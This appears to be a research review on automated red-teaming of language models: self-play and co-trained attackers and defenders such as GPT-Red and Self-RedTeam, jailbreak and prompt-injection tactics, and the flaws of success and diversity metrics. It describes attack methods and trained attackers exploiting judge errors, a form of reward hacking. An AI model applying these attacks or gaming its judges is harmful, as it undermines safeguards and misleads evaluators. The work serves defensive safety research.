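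The researchers removed three parts of the method one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the success rate of known attacks against the finished defender, as a mean and standard deviation in percent. WildJailbreak and DAN are public collections of jailbreak prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
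| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| Scores added without separate normalization | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Sides alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |

The full method did best on all three tests, but the evidence that each part helps is weak. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks was about ten points higher without the head start, but the standard error of that difference is also about ten points. The HarmBench difference is about twice its standard error. All of these figures measure the defender, so they don't show whether the head start made the attacks better or more varied.

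The ablation also tests only part of the progression from simple to multi-message attacks, because the "head start" it removes is single-message training. No experiment removes the multi-message stage, which played no part in these results because the co-trained defenders faced single-message attackers.

The attacker-only results also don't establish how much the multi-message training stage helps. Against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, the larger attacker succeeded 79.5% of the time with one message and 91.0% after the multi-message stage. But an untrained attacker improved from 33% to 60% just by being allowed more messages, so the extra messages could account for the trained attacker's gain.

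A head start didn't prevent the AdvGRPO attackers from converging on a few framings. The researchers stopped co-training once the attack reward leveled off, because more training risked fitting the defender to those framings. They suggest that the attackers' narrow range is why their defenders remained fairly weak against DAN.

### One model on both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request. Each role writes out reasoning that the other never sees.

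The researchers justify training both sides with a result from game theory. They write the contest as:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, and the defender $\pi_D$ replies with $y_D$. The judge's score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, including a plain refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The theorem is that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt.

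The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1, so the equilibrium score could be no higher. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't improve.

The guarantee does not establish that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A model could also meet it by refusing every request, so the actual training includes harmless requests. The guarantee gives no reason to expect varied attacks either, since no attack works at equilibrium.

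In an experiment on attack variety, researchers trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another by self-play, then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The fixed-defender attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. When rarely used tactics are given less weight, the fixed-defender attacker used the equivalent of 1.9 tactics and the self-play attacker 4.6. The self-play attacks were also less similar in meaning on average, and the fixed-defender attacker became steadily more repetitive during training.

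Part of that repetition came from rewrites that drifted from the original request's goal. Only about 60% of the rewrites by the attacker trained against a fixed defender kept the request's harmful or harmless character, and the attacker kept returning to subjects such as disinformation campaigns whatever request it was given. Checking more strictly that rewrites kept the original goal might have preserved some variety without a learning defender.

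Self-play without the private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all, less diverse even than those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Training against a defender that also learns was therefore not enough by itself to keep attacks varied in this set-up.

Self-play produced better defenders than training on a fixed set of attacks. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Both trained versions also received the same additional training on ordinary requests. The model trained on fixed attacks had resisted nearly all of them during training, so it had mostly learned to handle the attacks it had seen.

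### Three models in rotation

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, trained the judge as well. The attacker, defender and judge are separate copies of the same Qwen3 model, and training updates them one after another. The defender's reward distinguishes a refusal from a useful answer:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the reply is unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{if it is a plain refusal}\\ 1 & \text{if it is safe and helpful}\end{cases}$$

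The judge learns to make the same three-way distinction from the majority votes of several other models. An attacker can learn to exploit the consistent errors of a fixed judge, and updating the judge could correct some of them. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its size. After training, the largest judge was right on 98.2% of a test set and the smallest on only 56.2%, so the smallest models were learning from very noisy rewards.

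The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several defenders and for keeping to the original request. It loses reward when an attack resembles earlier successful ones in wording or meaning. Tan and colleagues tested this diversity penalty and the rotation separately. Without the rotation, only the attacker trained. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 1. The table's last two columns give attack success rates against two small open models.

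| Version | Diversity | Nemotron-Nano-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and diversity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Rotation only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Removing the penalty lowered diversity by 0.074, while removing the rotation lowered it by 0.432. The attacker with neither wrote nearly the same thing every time. It had the highest success rate on the easier model and the lowest on the harder one, which suggests that it had found one trick that suited weak targets.

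The score uses the same two kinds of similarity as the penalty, which favors attackers trained with the penalty. The large effect of the rotation is therefore more impressive, because the rotation doesn't directly reward a high score. But removing the rotation froze both the defender and the judge, so the experiment can't show whether updating the defender or the judge kept the attacks varied. The paper also reports no repeated runs. It compares diversity only at the fourth iteration, although one attacker trained for 16 and its attacks could have become less varied later.

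Tan and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against several defender models succeeded more often on all three test models than one trained against a single defender. They don't report how varied its attacks were.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

The largest published example of co-training is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The defenders also began as strong reasoning models. Starting the attacker from a capable general model is an alternative to a supervised warm-up, because such a model can already write some attacks that work and so earns some reward from the start.

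Each exercise starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The trainer picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a harmful goal. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The defender then continues its task from the point where it reads the attack.

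Each attack is first checked against the rules of the exercise. If it breaks them, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise, the attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. A defender that abandons the task as a precaution doesn't get full reward, even though the attack failed.

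For jailbreaks, the attacker earns more reward the closer the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for it in another form don't count.

In smaller experiments with one attacker and one defender, the attack success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped as the defender learned to resist the latest strategy. The attacker began with simple attempts to override instructions and later developed more elaborate deceptions. To find out whether it was forgetting old skills, the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them. This is good evidence of real progress, because an attacker alternating between two tricks would have failed against some of the old defenders.

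In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was learning. Wallace and colleagues found that a population of defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to probe each model for its own weaknesses. Suppose one attack works on every model 60% of the time, and each model also has a weakness that a tailored attack exploits 90% of the time. An attacker that can identify those weaknesses by testing draft attacks succeeds more often by learning all the tailored attacks than by repeating the general one.

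The researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them. However, all nine defenders were frozen, so the variety in this experiment came from differences between the models and not from their learning.

GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers by a wide margin in a re-creation of a public competition, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten unfamiliar scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a real vending machine run by an AI agent,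 including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

The paper leaves out much of the information needed to explain these results. It doesn't give the number of defenders in the final run, how often each one was updated, or the absolute amount of computing power used. No experiment varies only the scale of training. The researchers say that attackers trained without a learning defender were more prone to collapse and did worse on unfamiliar models, but they don't show the results. They judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them and report no diversity score. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has decided not to release the model, so outside researchers can't supply the missing information.

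### Hardening GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked that model in the competition scenarios, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a success rate of 0.05% for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version. Resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning rose the most, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

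GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so these tests mainly measure resistance to familiar kinds of attack. To test it on harder material, Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They left whole kinds of task, such as agentic coding, out of this training. Final resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors made a perfect score impossible on some of them. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but those attacks were fixed in advance, so the people who wrote them could not adapt to the new model.

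An attacker that Yin and colleagues trained outside OpenAI had more success than GPT-Red against GPT-5.6-Sol. It reached an ASR@10 of 7.3%, although its sequence of training targets didn't include that model. The figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because these tests used other tasks and counted success over ten attempts. But it shows that a model can resist GPT-Red and still be vulnerable to other trained attackers.

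It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also trained versions in between on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker, one that only followed a prompt, one that could also test its drafts on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports using trained attackers to harden defenders, at least against the direct injections tested.

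### Lasting variety or a delay

Several of these studies credit the learning defender with keeping attacks varied. Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL both measured much greater variety with co-training than with a fixed defender, and OpenAI's unpublished comparison suggests the same. But Tava found that attacks against a learning defender ended up about as narrow as attacks against a fixed one, though they took longer to narrow. Attacks also narrowed in OpenAI's single-defender runs and in AdvGRPO.

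The amount of training the defender gets may explain some of the disagreement. In Tava's co-trained run, the defender's updates were small, and attacks with the most common opening kept a slight advantage over the rest. Reversing that advantage would have rewarded the attacker for using other openings. Self-RedTeam trains both roles at every step, so a popular attack can stop being rewarded before it becomes dominant.

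Frequent updates aren't enough to keep attacks varied, since AdvGRPO gave both sides equal numbers of steps and its attackers still narrowed. The length of training matters too. Tava's co-trained attacker was still varied at the halfway point, so results from a run that ended there would have suggested that the learning defender had solved the problem. Self-RedTeam stopped after 200 steps, when its defender was almost always giving safe replies. Neither it nor TriPlay-RL shows what happens to variety over a much longer run.

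On present evidence, a learning defender slows the narrowing of an attacker's range of attacks, and a varied population of defenders is a more promising way to prevent it. Even this conclusion rests on OpenAI's brief account and a single demonstration with frozen models. A direct test would train attackers against either one defender or many, with the defenders either fixed or learning, and keep measuring the diversity of attacks well after the success rate levels off.

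## What success and diversity scores can and cannot show

An attacker's success rate depends on the judge's definition of success and on the judge's mistakes, while its diversity score depends on which differences the formula measures. Both scores can rise after a researcher adds a training stage, even if the attacker has become no more useful to a developer.

Definitions of success vary widely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming studies, found six ways of deciding whether a reply was harmful, including safety classifiers, harm ratings and definitions borrowed from earlier papers. Only three of the studies used human annotators.

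### What counts as a success

The crudest method of scoring an attack searches the reply for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none, so it also counts evasive or incoherent replies as successes.

For an attack to succeed in HarmBench, the target must do what was asked or clearly try to. A program that doesn't run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure the strength of a model's safety training separately from its ability. They also found that many classifiers from earlier papers did badly on three kinds of reply that are hard to judge: refusals that turn into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. The last kind matters for trained attackers, because the ones Beutel and colleagues trained often drew unsafe replies that had little to do with the attackers' goals.

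Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted a score for how much a reply would help someone with a harmful aim. Their judge first decides whether the target refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

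A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. Under HarmBench's rule, the same reply could count as a full success.

"Empty jailbreaks" are attacks that get past a refusal but yield nothing useful. An earlier paper reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the full replies were vacuous or incoherent. They then tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless multiple-choice questions.

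PAIR and a persuasion-based method, which both use a language model to write the attack, were exceptions. Attackers trained with reinforcement learning also write ordinary language, so they may do less damage to the target's answers, but this experiment didn't include any.

StrongREJECT could give full marks to a reply that is specific and convincing but wrong. Under its rubric, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must also choose the higher rating when in doubt, and each choice of 5 over 4 raises the score by 0.125.

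### How judge errors distort comparisons

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT were both within about 0.02 of the human average.

Later tests of automated judges were less reassuring. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labeled. Of the replies that HarmBench's classifier marked as successes, 83.5% were real successes (its precision), and it caught 97.4% of all real successes (its recall). Three general-purpose language models had a precision of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. If 40% of a set of attacks really worked, judges with these error rates would report success rates from about 3% to 47%.

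*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked at replies to attacks, which are harder to judge. Of 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's classifier had marked as harmful, people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and description of the ratings support this reading.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. This overstates the problem for ordinary use, since the selection left out all the plain refusals that StrongREJECT's classifier had recognized, but a trained attacker is rewarded for exactly the replies that a judge marks as harmful.

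Even a fairly accurate judge can create a difference between two equally good attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose two attackers each succeed half the time. TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30 for the first attacker's replies, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 for the second's. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. That 14-point gap is larger than the 9.3 points that imitation added in Jailbreak-R1.

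Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In this example the corrected rates are 45% and 38%, so half the gap remains, because the correction ignores the successes that the judge missed. Solving the formula for $\alpha$ removes the gap:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both attackers. It requires human labels for a sample of each attacker's results, including the apparent failures.

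### When the training judge is also the test judge

False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks work and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the rest, about two-thirds of the rewarded attacks are failures. Reinforcement learning makes those failures more common, and if the same judge is used for testing, the measured success rate rises. Many training stages are meant to help attackers that start with almost no real successes, but those attackers are therefore especially likely to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

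Mazeika and colleagues warn against testing a method on the score it was optimized for, and early experiments in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* illustrate why. Attackers rewarded directly by garak's detection programs produced simpler attacks, and exploited the detector more often, than attackers trained with a language-model judge and varied instructions.

A defender that trains against the same judge has the opposite incentive, to give harmful replies that the judge misses. Gao showed that such replies exist by deliberately changing judges' verdicts from harmful to safe. Two annotators checked 80 of the changed cases and found that all of them still contained the harmful content.

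In Curriculum of Models, gpt-oss-120b supplied both the reward and the test scores. Burzyński and colleagues therefore re-scored a sample of the test replies with five other models and again with gpt-oss-120b. Different judges agreed on 77.7% to 89.6% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while the two runs of gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.9%.

Randomness in the judge thus accounts for about seven points of disagreement. If the other judges are equally random, the remaining 3 to 15 points come from different standards. The researchers noticed some judges accepting answers that others rejected as technically flawed. Agreement also overstates reliability when most replies fail, because two judges that each passed 20% of replies at random would still agree 68% of the time.

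Disagreement on this scale is unlikely to explain the method's largest leads, such as its 45% success rate against gpt-oss-120b, compared with 4% for direct training. The success rates below 1% on some goals are much less reliable. The other judges tended to score gpt-oss-120b's replies lower than it did, so every method's success against that target may be overstated. As Burzyński and colleagues point out, agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, and checking that would probably take human experts.

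### Why diversity measures disagree

In Tava's second study, the average embedding distance between attacks fell to 52% to 71% of its starting value, depending on the arm. A measure of wording stayed within 4% of its first reading throughout. It was based on the Jaccard distance between the sets of three-word sequences, $S_a$ and $S_b$, in two attacks:

$$d_J(a,b)=1-\frac{|S_a\cap S_b|}{|S_a\cup S_b|}$$

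The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no three-word sequence. The four-word opening that most attacks came to share barely affects it. An attack of 50 different words has 48 three-word sequences, so two such attacks that share only a four-word opening have 2 of 94 distinct sequences in common, and their distance is 0.98. The average was already 0.95 after the first iteration, so it had almost no room to rise, and it would have fallen noticeably only if the attacker had begun copying long passages.

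Embedding distance has the opposite weakness, since it can fall for reasons unrelated to how an attack works. The average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, which can lower the distance by itself, so Tava also compared attacks of similar length. In the co-trained arm, this adjustment reduced the measured fall in diversity by 29%, but by only about 5% when the same attacker wrote a fresh set of attacks. In the arm with half the learning rate, the reductions were 46% and 37%. The adjustment is imprecise because most of the later attacks were long, leaving few shorter ones to compare, so these data can't establish how much of the fall in diversity was due to length.

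In one of Tava's earlier runs, attacks became more diverse across strategy families but less diverse within them. The mix of families became more even, going from the equivalent of 2.5 equally common families to 3.6, while the average embedding distance between attacks in the same family fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

Counting distinct attacks also requires deciding how different two attacks must be. Kwon and colleagues found that their count of unique attacks changed with the similarity threshold, and that it rose much faster for some methods than for others. But some differences between methods are too large for the threshold to matter much. An attacker they trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in 91.7% of 1,024 attempts but produced only three unique attacks.

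### Diversity and coverage

Suppose a shop's chatbot will reveal a secret discount code in response to any of five approaches: role-play, false authority, an unusual language, encoded text, or a request spread over several messages. One attacker writes 100 role-play attacks with different characters, settings and vocabulary. Another writes 25 plain attacks for each of four approaches and reuses much of its wording. With invented scores, the results might be:

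| Set of attacks | Attacks that succeed (%) | Average embedding distance | Weaknesses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied role-play | 90 | 0.40 | 1 of 5 |
| Four plain approaches | 60 | 0.25 | 4 of 5 |

The role-play set has the higher success rate and diversity score, but a developer who used it to repair the chatbot would leave four weaknesses unfixed, compared with one if they used the other set.

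Researchers can't fill in the last column for a real target, so they use proxies. One is success on goals that the attacker didn't train on, such as the 39 new goals used to test Curriculum of Models. This shows whether the attacker has learned something general or only memorized answers to its training goals. In the NVIDIA experiments, success on some unfamiliar goals peaked early while success on familiar ones kept improving, a sign of overfitting that researchers would have missed if they had tested only familiar goals.

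But an attacker with one trick that works for every goal would get a perfect score on new goals. The role-play attacker might get a shop's chatbot to reveal its customers' addresses as easily as its discount codes. Success on new goals measures how widely a weakness applies, and only indirectly measures how many weaknesses the attacker has found.

The test also works only if the attacker and the judge are given the same goal. For some of NVIDIA's unfamiliar goals, every attacker scored zero because the model that wrote the instructions had changed the goal, while the detector still checked for the original behavior.

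A closer proxy is success after the target has been trained to resist another method's attacks. If training on the role-play set repairs only that weakness, three-quarters of the plain attacks still aim at open weaknesses. The role-play attacks, however, stop working if training on the plain set repairs all four of its weaknesses. This difference shows that the plain set has wider coverage, without anyone having to list the weaknesses. Stable-GFlowNet's cross-attack test used this reasoning.

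This proxy works only if the training repairs what the attacks exploit and little else. Results from Mazeika and colleagues suggest that repairs can be fairly specific. After they hardened a model against GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a request, GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant model. The hardened model improved less against dissimilar attacks such as PAIR and TAP. Researchers also need to match the number of distinct attacks in the two sets and check that the defender hasn't simply learned to refuse more.

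### A fair test of staging

A test of a three-stage pipeline would train several attackers from the same base model against the same target:

| Training order | What a comparison with the full pipeline shows |
|---|---|
| Imitation, exploration, attack | This is the full pipeline |
| Exploration, attack | What imitation adds |
| Imitation, attack | What exploration adds |
| Exploration, imitation, attack | Whether the order matters |
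| All examples and rewards together throughout | Whether separate stages matter |
| Attack only | What both early stages add |

Attackers trained without imitation should still get the example attacks another way, such as in their prompts, so that only the training differs.

Equal budgets are hard to arrange when one attacker has an exploration stage like Jailbreak-R1's, which uses computing time but doesn't query the target. An attacker that skips this stage and spends the time on the attack stage instead will send the target more queries. If it sends the same number of queries, it will train for less time. Running the comparison both ways would show whether the result depends on matching computing time or queries. The budget should also include the resources used to prepare examples and make weakened copies.

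The test should also include an untrained attacker with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times to a Llama 2 chat model set to produce highly random output. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Different judges scored the two results, and many of the requests were barely harmful, but repetition alone clearly accounts for much of the measured success.

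The number of training runs should depend on how much results vary. Across Tava's three earlier runs, the standard deviation of retained diversity was 0.16 near the start of training and 0.03 at the end. For a difference of 0.10 to be twice its standard error, researchers would need about 20 runs of each version with the larger standard deviation, but only one or two with the smaller. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three runs, and success rates may vary by a different amount.

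Researchers should compare diversity and coverage at similar levels of success, because an attacker that has learned little may not have narrowed yet. At iteration 12, Tava's half-learning-rate arm was more varied than the co-trained arm, but far fewer of its attacks succeeded. At checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the co-trained arm was more varied, having kept 93% of its diversity while the half-rate arm had kept 75%.

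A judge that was not used in training should score the results, and people should check a sample from every attacker. Each comparison should report both success and coverage.

The cost isn't prohibitive, at least with open models. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 on each single-goal run and $200 on each run with several goals. Five runs of all six versions would cost around $6,000 at the higher price, plus the cost of human labeling.

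No published study of staging has all these controls. Guo and colleagues report one run of each version of Jailbreak-R1 and don't report matched budgets. Burzyński and colleagues did three runs and had nearly equal budgets, but they used the same judge for training and testing and didn't report diversity. Yin and colleagues report neither diversity nor the number of queries in each stage.

Lee and colleagues came closer, with five runs and a test on hardened models, but they did not include a GFlowNet attacker trained without a supervised warm-up. None of these studies trained an attacker on the same stages in a different order.
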